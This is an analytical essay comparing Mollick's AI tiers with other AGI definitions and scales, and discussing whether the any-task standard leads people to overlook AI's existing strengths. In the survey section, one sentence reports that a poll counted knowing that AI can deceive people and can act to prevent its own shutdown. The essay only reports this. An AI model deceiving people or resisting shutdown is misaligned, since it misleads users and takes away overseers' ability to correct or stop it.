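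His example was programming. Anthropic had just reported that AI wrote 80% of its code and that each developer was shipping eight times as much. This is a large gain in quantity, but the amount of code is a poor measure of software quality. The figures also don't include what the agents would have produced without the developers, so they aren't evidence of synergy.

*Co-Intelligence* had described two ways of working with AI, the centaur and the cyborg. *Co-Existence* adds the conjurer. Arnold (2026), in *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice*, explains the difference:

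- A centaur draws a clear line between the person's part of the work and the AI's, and checks the AI's part.
- A cyborg passes the work back and forth until it is hard to tell who did what, but stays involved throughout.
- A conjurer hands over a substantial task and judges what comes back.

The same person can work alone, work with an AI, and hand tasks over to an AI. Arnold, who writes about AI in education, always reads interview material and sorts it into initial themes without AI. Once familiar with the material, Arnold might refine the themes with an AI. Arnold gives the week's circulars straight to the AI for a summary.

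Mollick also used AI in different ways on the same project. He wrote every chapter draft of *Co-Existence* himself, then had AI models comment on the chapters and check facts. For the book's website, he gave Claude the text, the cover and a few instructions, then suggested changes to the site it built. The website took minutes to make, while the one for his previous book had taken hours.

Mollick gives a practical reason for the third category, conjuring. Centaurs and cyborgs both stay in the loop, but "you can only be in so many loops at once." He considers conjuring the most powerful way to use AI, but says it carries new risks because people lose control over how the AI gets its results.

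### Whether delegation still fits the definition

Someone who delegates a task to AI is still working with it in the ordinary sense, but co-intelligence depends on whether the person makes the result better than the AI would have alone.

This is easiest to see if the person does nothing except accept or reject. Suppose a share $a$ of the AI's drafts are good. The person rejects a bad draft with probability $r_b$ and a good one with probability $r_g$, and asks for a fresh draft after every rejection. The share of *accepted* drafts that are good is then

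$$\frac{a(1 - r_g)}{a(1 - r_g) + (1 - a)(1 - r_b)}.$$

If 80% of an AI's drafts are good, and a person rejects half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones, about 88% of the accepted drafts are good. The person has improved on the AI's work just by rejecting drafts. If 88% is also better than the person could have done alone, this is synergy, and it fits Mollick's definition.

The formula gives an improvement only if $r_b > r_g$, so the person has to be better than chance at telling bad work from good. If they can't tell the difference, they get the same quality the AI would have delivered alone. Judging work is often easier than doing it, since most people can tell a broken website from a working one. But it can also be very hard. The freelance client who received an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom could easily have accepted it without noticing that the 3D model behind it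 was crude.

The same is true if a second AI can check the drafts equally well. The person then only decides what to ask for. Whether that counts depends on what "AI alone" means for an agent, because somebody always has to give it a task. If the first instruction counted as working together, the AI would never work alone and the team could not be compared with it. It seems fairer to give the AI the same first instruction in both cases and count only what the person does afterwards. The charts Mollick made with Claude would then be co-intelligence if his choices and requests for improvement made them better than Claude's first attempt. They probably did, though nobody compared the two.

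It also matters whether "performance" means quality or quantity. A person who supervises ten agents may get ten times as much done while checking each piece of work less carefully. That can be enormous augmentation, but it is unlikely to be synergy if the measure is quantity, because the agents could produce even more without waiting for human review.

The inventory game is one of the few experiments that compared delegation with closer collaboration. People who made every decision themselves with the AI's advice scored 0.534. When the AI placed the orders, it scored 0.482 with no guidance and 0.464 when people could only give it general guidance every four rounds. This is a harsh test of delegation, because players couldn't reject a bad order and ask for another, as someone can when they ask an AI for a chart or a website. But many real tasks have the same limit, since an agent can't take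 back an email it has sent to a customer or an invoice it has paid.

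## Whether the tiers form one scale, and how other graded schemes compare

The upper three of Mollick's four tiers nearly form one scale, on which a system that reaches one tier has already reached those below it. Co-intelligence doesn't fit that scale because it describes a way of working rather than a level of ability. Mollick numbered the tiers from 1 to 4, and One Useful Thing presents them as stages in the development of AGI, which suggests that all four belong on one scale.

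### Which tiers imply which

A machine beats the average expert at a task $t$ if $P_M(t) > P_E(t)$. Let $C$ be the set of clearly defined, important and intellectually challenging tasks, $J$ the tasks in one job, and $T$ all tasks. The upper three tiers then differ only in where the machine has to win:

$$\text{focused intelligence:}\quad P_M(t) > P_E(t) \text{ for some } t \in C$$

$$\text{weak AGI:}\quad P_M(t) > P_E(t) \text{ for every } t \in J, \text{ for at least one job } J$$

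$$\text{AGI:}\quad P_M(t) > P_E(t) \text{ for every } t \in T.$$

Under these definitions, AGI implies weak AGI, because a machine that outperforms a human at every task also does so at every task in any one job. This holds only if "a human" in Mollick's definition of AGI means at least the average expert, because a machine could outperform an ordinary adult at every task without outperforming an expert.

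*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to any comparison with "a human" because people differ in upbringing, education and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition. The objection is serious, but it applies less to "an average expert", because researchers can recruit fifty qualified accountants and measure their performance. Focused intelligence and weak AGI therefore have a firmer standard than AGI.

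Weak AGI doesn't always imply focused intelligence. Driverless taxis probably meet the practical reading of weak AGI, but driving isn't intellectually challenging the way diagnosing a disease is. The implication holds only for jobs with at least one task in $C$, and most professions have one. Focused intelligence doesn't imply weak AGI, because a machine could beat experts at a thousand separate tasks and still be unable to do any whole job.

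### How focused intelligence can end co-intelligence

Suppose a lawyer working alone finds 80% of the risky clauses in a set of contracts, an AI alone finds 65%, and together they find 88%. This is co-intelligence because the team beats both members. A year later, a new version of the AI finds 92% alone. The lawyer still catches a few clauses the AI misses but also dismisses some of its correct warnings, so together they find 89%. The AI has reached focused intelligence and the pair no longer qualifies as co-intelligence, even though the lawyer is no worse and the team is slightly better than before.

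This fits the experiments on synergy, in which, on average, teams did better than either member alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. An AI reaches focused intelligence when it becomes stronger than the average expert, so synergy becomes less likely at that point.

The change needn't come for everyone at once. The best lawyers may still find more than 92% of the clauses, and they could improve on the AI's work for years after the average lawyer no longer can. Even AGI wouldn't logically rule out co-intelligence, since a person might still catch an occasional mistake. But checking an AI's work is also a task, so under the any-task standard a second copy of the AI would do it better than a person.

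On a single scale, a system that reaches a higher tier still meets the lower ones. Mollick's list makes more sense as a three-step scale of ability, plus a separate question for each field about whether people still improve the result.

### A system judged on 12 tasks

Consider an imaginary AI system that researchers have compared with average experts on 12 tasks, four in each of three jobs.

| Job | Beats the average expert at | Loses at |
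|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Recording payments, checking accounts against bank statements, sending invoices, preparing monthly reports | Nothing |
| Paralegal | Searching documents, summarising them, drafting letters | Getting witnesses to return calls |
| Language tutor | Correcting written exercises | Teaching pronunciation, planning a course, keeping students motivated |

At the four tasks it loses, the system does about as well as an adult with no training in the job.

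By Mollick's tiers, the system is weak AGI because it beats the average bookkeeper at the whole job, assuming those four tasks are the whole job. It has focused intelligence at any important and intellectually challenging task that it wins. It isn't AGI, because it loses at four tasks. The researchers didn't test people working with it, so we don't know whether it has reached co-intelligence.

The system's highest grade is weak AGI, but that grade would mislead a language school that wanted to replace its tutors. Mollick's grades are informative only when paired with a specific task or job.

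### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The best-known alternative to Mollick's tiers is Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Position*. The levels grade a system's performance separately from its generality. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

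| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
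| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | None |

There is also a Level 0 for tools without AI, such as calculators.

"Skilled adults" are the people who have the relevant skill, who aren't always experts. Only radiologists and a few other doctors can read a scan, so for that task focused intelligence starts at about the Competent level. But the comparison group for writing English is everyone literate and fluent. A professional copywriter is probably well above the middle of that group, so an AI might have to reach the Expert level to beat the average copywriter.

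Focused intelligence therefore belongs in the narrow column, from Competent or Expert upwards. It does not reach Superhuman if the best people still beat the AI, as Mollick expected. Narrow systems that beat everyone have a separate cell, though they don't fit any of his tiers.

However, the grid doesn't separate focused intelligence from weak AGI. A job is a set of tasks, so an AI that can do one of a bookkeeper's tasks and an AI that can do all of them both go in the narrow column. The Levels distinguish more degrees of performance than Mollick's tiers do, but fewer degrees of range.

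To get a grade in the general column, a system has to reach that level on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, which made them Emerging AGI. Models have improved a lot since then, but nobody can grade the new ones properly because the paper describes what a good benchmark would be like without providing one.

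Morris and colleagues also declined to specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expected it to be very high and probably not 100%. The imaginary system beats the average expert at eight of its 12 tasks, or 67%. If those tasks were a fair sample of all cognitive work, the system would be Competent AGI if "most" meant more than half, but only Emerging AGI if it meant 90%, which would require 11 tasks. Three jobs are a tiny part of all cognitive work, so one could also call it a narrow system that is Competent at bookkeeping.

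The Levels grade what a system is capable of, which may be more than its users get from it. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 was at the Expert level but might be only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write good enough prompts.

A separate scale for autonomy runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A learner driver, for example, needs to practise without automation, however good self-driving cars become.

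Co-intelligence fits best under "consultant" and "collaborator" on the autonomy scale, which the Levels keep separate from capability, while Mollick's list combines the two in one order. But the autonomy scale describes how people and AI share the work, not whether sharing it helps. The lawyer and AI who together did worse than the AI alone would still count as collaborating.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "weak" AGI differently from Mollick, as general-purpose AI that performs at the level of an average human. This requires a broader range than Mollick's weak AGI but much less skill. "Partial" AGI performs most tasks at expert level, and "full" AGI performs roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. The imaginary system would count as partial AGI if its range were wide enough.

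### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and isn't a binary property. They want to know *how* general a system is, because that affects its likely impact on society. Their scale has six steps:

- G.0: no ability at any task
- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
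- G.3: several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic
- G.4: most domains of human cognitive work
- G.5: all of them.

This is a good objection to the two columns in DeepMind's grid, but less so to the idea behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the *range* of tasks at which a system reaches a given level, and a range can be as wide or narrow as one likes. One could simply report it for each level $\ell$:

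$$G(\ell) = \frac{\text{number of tasks at level } \ell \text{ or above}}{\text{number of tasks}}.$$

The imaginary system has $G(\text{Emerging}) = 100\%$ and $G(\text{Competent}) = 67\%$, and nobody has to decide whether 67% is "most". Morris and colleagues similarly suggested that developers publish each model's mixture of performance levels.

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the imaginary system is at G.2 if only its bookkeeping is good enough to count, and at G.3 if its paralegal work counts too. Focused intelligence requires only G.1. Weak AGI requires G.2 for a job whose tasks are closely related, such as bookkeeping, and G.3 for a more varied one, such as a lawyer's. AGI requires G.5.

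A system can rank high on this scale without beating experts, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four real systems on generality, autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their surroundings) and the complexity of the goals they can pursue.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
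| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than a Waymo car, but the car is the better candidate for weak AGI because it does one job well enough to replace the driver. Generality is therefore a poor substitute for Mollick's tiers, though it is useful alongside them. The other three dimensions depend on how people use a system and what it can control, so the 12 test results provide little evidence about them.

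### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI shared its own scale with employees in July 2024, two months after Mollick's essay. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages, which come from a document that Bloomberg had obtained:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents can take actions.
4. Innovators can aid in invention.
5. Organizations can do the work of an organization.

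According to PYMNTS, a reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and an agent can spend several days acting for its user. OpenAI put itself at the first stage and thought it was close to the second.

OpenAI's scale doesn't mark where AGI begins. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, found this odd for a company whose mission is to make AGI benefit humanity. The company's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the last stage, though it seems the natural starting point, doesn't match that definition. For example, an AI that could run an online shop without staff would be doing the work of an organisation, but might be useless at most other work.

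The stages also don't build on one another. AlphaFold helps scientists make discoveries but can't hold a conversation, so it arguably meets the fourth stage without meeting the first. The list mixes abilities (reasoning), ways of working (acting alone) and results (inventions). Mollick's list similarly mixes ability with co-intelligence.

By late 2026, AI has clearly reached the second stage in many fields and the fourth in mathematics, where it helps mathematicians find new proofs. Whether it has reached the third depends on how "agent" is defined, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI now defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Software that books a restaurant table in a minute could qualify under that definition, but not under the 2024 description, which mentions work lasting several days.

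The imaginary system's 12 results don't determine its stage either. With the same scores, it would be an agent if it kept a company's books for a month without help, but at most a reasoner if somebody had to give it each invoice and ask for the next step.

### The AGI Score

Another approach gives each system a single number. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on which mental abilities correlate. The theory underlies most modern intelligence tests.

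The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities and gives each a score $s_i$ from 0 to 100%. The AGI Score is the plain average:

$$\text{AGI Score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i.$$

A score of 100% means AGI. Many of the questions are easy for people, such as whether it takes longer to make a sandwich or bake bread. The table gives the points, out of ten, that two OpenAI models earned for each ability.

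| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

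Both scores are now history. In August 2026, the project's website still had none for any newer model.

The AGI Score can't grade the imaginary system, because the 12 tasks come from jobs and don't isolate the ten abilities. The paper deliberately leaves out specialised professional skills and physical abilities, and says its score doesn't directly predict automation. A machine that scored 100% would match a well-educated adult but might not be weak AGI, because such an adult can't necessarily do a bookkeeper's job. A driverless taxi could be weak AGI with a score close to zero.

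### What a plain average hides

GPT-5 scored 57% overall even though it scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a plain average is misleading because it lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability limits the others.

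Fourati replaces the plain average with a generalized mean:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $p$ determines how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ this is the plain average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of all the scores multiplied together. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity only the weakest ability counts. To avoid choosing one value, Fourati takes the average over all values from −1 to 1:

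$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{AGI}_p \, dp.$$

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over $p$ from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati uses 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference.)

The imaginary system wins at all four of its bookkeeping tasks, three of its four paralegal tasks and one of its four tutoring tasks. A rival that won at three, three and two would also win at eight of 12 overall, so both would have a plain average of 67%. But the rival would have a higher geometric mean (66% against 57%) and a higher harmonic mean (64% against 47%).

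Mollick's tiers rank the two systems in the opposite order. The original system is weak AGI because it can do one whole job, while the rival can't do any. An employer looking for a bookkeeper should prefer the original, but someone who wants an assistant without serious gaps should prefer the rival, so a single score can't rank the systems correctly for both.

Fourati's criticism of the plain average is sound, but the replacement depends heavily on how it handles zeros. If any ability scores zero, the geometric mean should be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% is consistent with a floor of one millionth of the full score. With a floor of 1%, the same abilities would give a geometric mean of about 39%, and the average over $p$ would rise from 24% to about 36%. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory precisely enough to choose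 between those floors.

Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and easier puzzles would have changed the comparison without any change in GPT-5.

The general point holds despite these objections. Fourati considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on long-term memory storage. The plain average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would jump to about 54%. For a job that depends on remembering what a client said last month, the geometric mean probably better reflects how much the improvement would matter.

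### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's newer framework doesn't produce an overall score. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that earlier benchmarks, including the AGI Score, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

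Researchers first test the AI on many private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party should check those tasks. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the AI beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

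If an AI is below the median on even one of the ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with at least some real tasks. If it is above the median on all ten, it should do well in many situations. If it is at the 99th percentile on all ten, it can match almost anyone in the sample. They don't require it to beat the best person in the sample, because the maximum is hard to estimate reliably.

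This is much closer to a measurement than the 2023 Levels, but the published profiles describe hypothetical systems. There are still few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Tools also make the results harder to interpret, because an AI that looks up a historical date shows that it can search the internet, not that it remembers the date.

The comparison group is also easier to beat than Mollick's average expert. Burnell and colleagues say cognitive tests can't replace tests on the work itself, and that researchers still have to find out how a weakness in one faculty affects performance in practice. As with the AGI Score, the imaginary system's 12 results can't be turned into a profile, because drafting a letter or planning a course uses several faculties at once.

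### Where "Jagged AGI" fits

In April 2025, Mollick suggested the label "Jagged AGI", which isn't among his four tiers. He didn't know whether OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the problems with defining it, but thought the new label could credibly apply to them. He described them as "superhuman in enough areas to result in real changes" to work and life, but also unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to find out where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

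Jagged AGI is a general system that has focused intelligence at many tasks and surprising gaps at others. It isn't a step between weak AGI and AGI, because it doesn't require an AI to do any whole job. Mollick excludes calculators, which are superhuman at some things and useless at the rest, because they can't do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones they weren't specifically trained for. In DeepMind's grid, a jagged AGI could be Emerging AGI overall and Expert or better at a subset of tasks.

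The need for human expertise also connects the label to co-intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable. But a person who knows where an AI is reliable may only need to choose which tasks to give it, which is useful but isn't synergy on any of those tasks.

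The imaginary system might qualify, since its results vary from four out of four to one out of four, but it is hard to be sure because "enough areas" has no threshold. The label describes AI in 2025 and 2026 well, but people can't use it to settle whether a particular system has passed a threshold.

### What each scheme can settle

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined how well definitions of AGI could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. The criteria were whether a definition provides a clear test, requires breadth, takes a position on autonomy, specifies the comparison group, and keeps a stable meaning over time.

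| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| ARC-AGI (learning new skills) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

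Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definition in the first row could support the claim, and only with a favourable choice of tasks. The systems ranked as Emerging on the Levels, and neither the AGI Score nor ARC-AGI supported the claim. It could not be judged against OpenAI's charter without evidence about how much work AI could take over. The models of late 2026 might be classified differently, but the definitions would still conflict.

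The imaginary system shows the danger of the first row. A company that chose its list of tasks after seeing the results could drop the four failures and announce that its AI had beaten the average expert at every task tested. That claim would be worthless as evidence of AGI, even though each result would be true.

One person chose the definitions and made these ratings, and nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. "High" for a clear test means only that people can run the test and agree on the result. Aguilera Briones points out that a memory test that works well on people may not measure the same thing in a machine.

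The audit also records who wrote each definition, who benefits from the verdict and who can change the rules. DeepMind wrote the Levels and also builds systems that the Levels grade. That is a reason to want someone else to run the tests, though it doesn't make the Levels wrong.

Aguilera Briones didn't rate Mollick's tiers, but the same criteria are useful for assessing them. Focused intelligence has a clear comparison group, and a single study could settle a claim about it if the researchers chose the task and recruited the experts beforehand. Testing a claim of weak AGI would also require an agreed list of the job's tasks, which doesn't exist for most jobs. A study could refute a claim of AGI but couldn't confirm it.

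All three of Mollick's definitions would do badly on autonomy, because they don't say how much help the machine may have. If somebody has to tell the imaginary system when to send each invoice, the company still needs a bookkeeper, even though the system beats the average bookkeeper at all four tasks.

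## Does the single standard hide what AI already does better?

Mollick's first criticism of the any-task standard, in One Useful Thing, is that it may "blind us to areas where AI is already better than a human." He made the point in half a sentence, but it can be set out as an argument:

1. An AI's weakest task decides whether it meets the any-task standard.
2. People and institutions judge AI mainly by whether it meets that standard.
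3. They therefore overlook tasks at which AI is already ahead.

By definition, a machine fails the single standard if people remain better at even one task, so the result depends on its weakest task. A model can go from terrible to superhuman at mathematics and still fail because it can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

The claim about attention is about how people behave, so logic can't establish it. A doctor may think AGI is decades away and still know that AI is good at reading mammograms. Supporting the claim requires evidence that people judge AI by the any-task standard and know less about what AI can do as a result.

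### What surveys show

Most people don't seem to have AGI in mind when they think about AI. For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), researchers asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind. Chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%, and AGI isn't among the answers that at least 3% of people gave. (The question asked for a technology, so someone who thinks of AGI as the goal might still have answered "ChatGPT".)

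Many people do seem to underrate AI. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 Americans how AI compares with humans at answering three kinds of question (*Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*).

| Questions that require | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

Fewer than half of respondents think AI is better at factual questions, although the best model now gets 79% right on a test whose questions only experts in each field should be able to answer. But the results also count against Mollick's argument, because opinions differ by the kind of question. People already grade AI area by area instead of applying one all-or-nothing standard. Heavy users of AI rated it higher in all three areas. Experience may have taught them what it can do, or they may use it more because they already thought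 well of it.

People know some of AI's abilities much better than others. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll that quizzed 2,000 US adults on 16 things AI might or might not be able to do. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15% got fewer than eight. Many knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew it could deceive people, and fewer still knew it could act to prevent its own shutdown. Some of the answers counted as right are open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published the results.

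AI experts generally expect more of AI than the public does, even though they hear about AGI far more than anyone else and should be the most affected if the standard hid AI's strengths. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, based on a 2024 survey, reports that experts were far more likely than the public to think AI could outperform people at driving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes forecasts of AI's abilities in which the public and the experts agreed only 9% of the time. Where they differed, the public usually expected slower progress.

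The one exception was that the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The public's forecast was better, because OpenAI announced a proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November.

Experts know more about AI for many reasons, so this comparison can't settle the question. Nobody seems to have tested whether the any-task standard itself makes people overlook AI's strengths. Researchers could do so fairly easily by giving half of a group the any-task definition and the other half Mollick's tiers, then asking everyone how AI compares with average experts at tasks where the answer is known. If the people given the any-task definition underrated AI more, that would support Mollick's claim.

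### The Overhang

In September 2026, Mollick returned to the neglect of existing AI in *The Overhang*, named for the gap between what AI models can do and what almost anyone does with them. He argues that people barely use the abilities of current models and often don't know about them.

He was one of those people. He asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his book, and it built an animated scene in Blender, a professional 3D program he hadn't known it could use. The film took 45 minutes. He also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It placed the roughly 5,000 books it could identify among 27,000 shelf slots, and marked every book as certain, a guess or unknown.

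These examples are good evidence that even a close observer can miss an important ability. Mollick missed it because a model's abilities are hard to list in advance and users often discover them by accident, not because he was waiting for AGI.

He partly blames attention, writing that "a sole focus on future AIs" ignores how capable AI already is. This is close to his 2024 argument but differs from it, because someone can worry about future AI without applying the any-task standard. He gives more weight to slow human systems and to users who don't bring their own knowledge to the work. For instance, an AI contains a great deal of knowledge about design, but users who don't know what to ask for tend not to get it.

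OpenAI has tried to measure the overhang. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* reports that a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" as the median user on the same paid plan. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI profits from heavier use and equates more machine reasoning with more productivity. The objection seems right, because someone who only needs help with a short email loses nothing by using little machine reasoning. The figure therefore can't show how many people are unaware of what they could do with ChatGPT.

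OpenAI's interest in the overhang is also awkward for Mollick's argument. The company says it aims to build AGI, yet its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) called tracking the overhang "a key focus for the world". OpenAI has an obvious reason to care about these unused abilities, since it sells them, but aiming for AGI hasn't stopped it from noticing them.

### Other reasons for the neglect

Slow institutions may explain better than any definition of AGI why organizations don't use AI for things it already does well. Wealth Professional's *AI hype outpaces reality as adoption, trust and bias gaps persist* lists the main obstacles to companies' use of AI as cost, a shortage of qualified staff, doubts about the return on investment and unease about letting machines decide. A hospital that knows AI reads scans well still has to buy the software, train its staff and decide who is liable for a mistake.

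Some people know about AI's strengths and want a human anyway. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), 81% of Americans wanted both AI and a person to read medical scans even if AI alone proved more accurate. Neither better information about AI's accuracy nor a better definition of AGI would change their minds.

Others have an outdated picture of AI. *The AI perception gap* (thisnick, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks many people tried a free version of ChatGPT a year ago and still judge AI by it.

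The explanation closest to Mollick's is that people focus on AI's mistakes. In Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026), the software executive Dan Adika complains that if an AI is wrong 1% of the time and a person 10% of the time, all the attention goes to the AI's 1%. This also judges AI by its weakest results, but people can do it without having heard of AGI. If Adika is right, people would probably keep doing this even if the definition of AGI changed.

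Differences between occupations also favour these explanations. Programmers hear the same definitions of AGI as everyone else, if not more of them, yet they have taken up AI much faster than most professions. Unlike a standard that is the same for everyone, cost, liability and the ease of checking results can explain why some fields neglect AI and others don't.

### Tracking single fields without giving up the standard

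A person can use the any-task standard for AGI and other measures for everything else. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd's standard is that you would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job. Todd thinks AI clearly hasn't met that standard, but also describes AI as superhuman in some ways. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra still lacks a creative spark. He uses it anyway because it helps him get more done.

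Institutions can do the same. Microsoft had more reason than almost anyone to watch for AGI. According to natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*, Microsoft's original agreement with OpenAI let OpenAI's board declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to the technology. Microsoft built its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and compared it with physicians while that clause was in force. The companies removed the clause in April 2026.

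AI companies' safety frameworks go furthest in separating fields. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has separate thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It can reach that level in cybersecurity by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model could cross either threshold while being useless at most jobs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also used thresholds for particular dangers.

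Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) that AI's abilities are so uneven that it could already be dangerous in some ways while remaining weak in others. Scientists therefore need to test carefully for the dangerous abilities rather than wait for AGI.

The frameworks therefore support part of Mollick's criticism. Companies needed separate thresholds because they could not have used the any-task standard to judge when a model becomes dangerous. Anyone who used only that standard would miss a great deal, but it is hard to find people who do, which weakens his argument.

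### The opposite mistake

Grading AI by its strengths can mislead people too. Focused intelligence depends on a machine's best task, whereas AGI depends on its worst, so focused intelligence is easy to claim by accident. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the average expert at 100 tasks, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a clear win through luck alone. About five tests will show one, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A company that published only those five results would seem to have reached focused intelligence five times. Repeating the tests would expose most of the false wins, but companies rarely wait to do that before announcing a model.

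AI's real strengths can also mislead people. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI was getting so good at recognising images. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) points out that ten years later the American College of Radiology called staff shortages the profession's biggest challenge. Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but he treated that one task as the whole job.

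*The 99th percentile illusion in AI* argues that the public image of AI already comes from its best performances under favourable conditions. Most people have little experience of their own to correct that image, since Microsoft estimates that only 16.3% of the world's population used generative AI in 2025. If the paper is right, public discussion gives AI's strengths too much attention, which is nearly the reverse of Mollick's worry. Both could be true of different people. Someone who reads about a mathematical breakthrough may expect too much of AI, while a colleague who remembers a bad answer from an old chatbot may expect too little.

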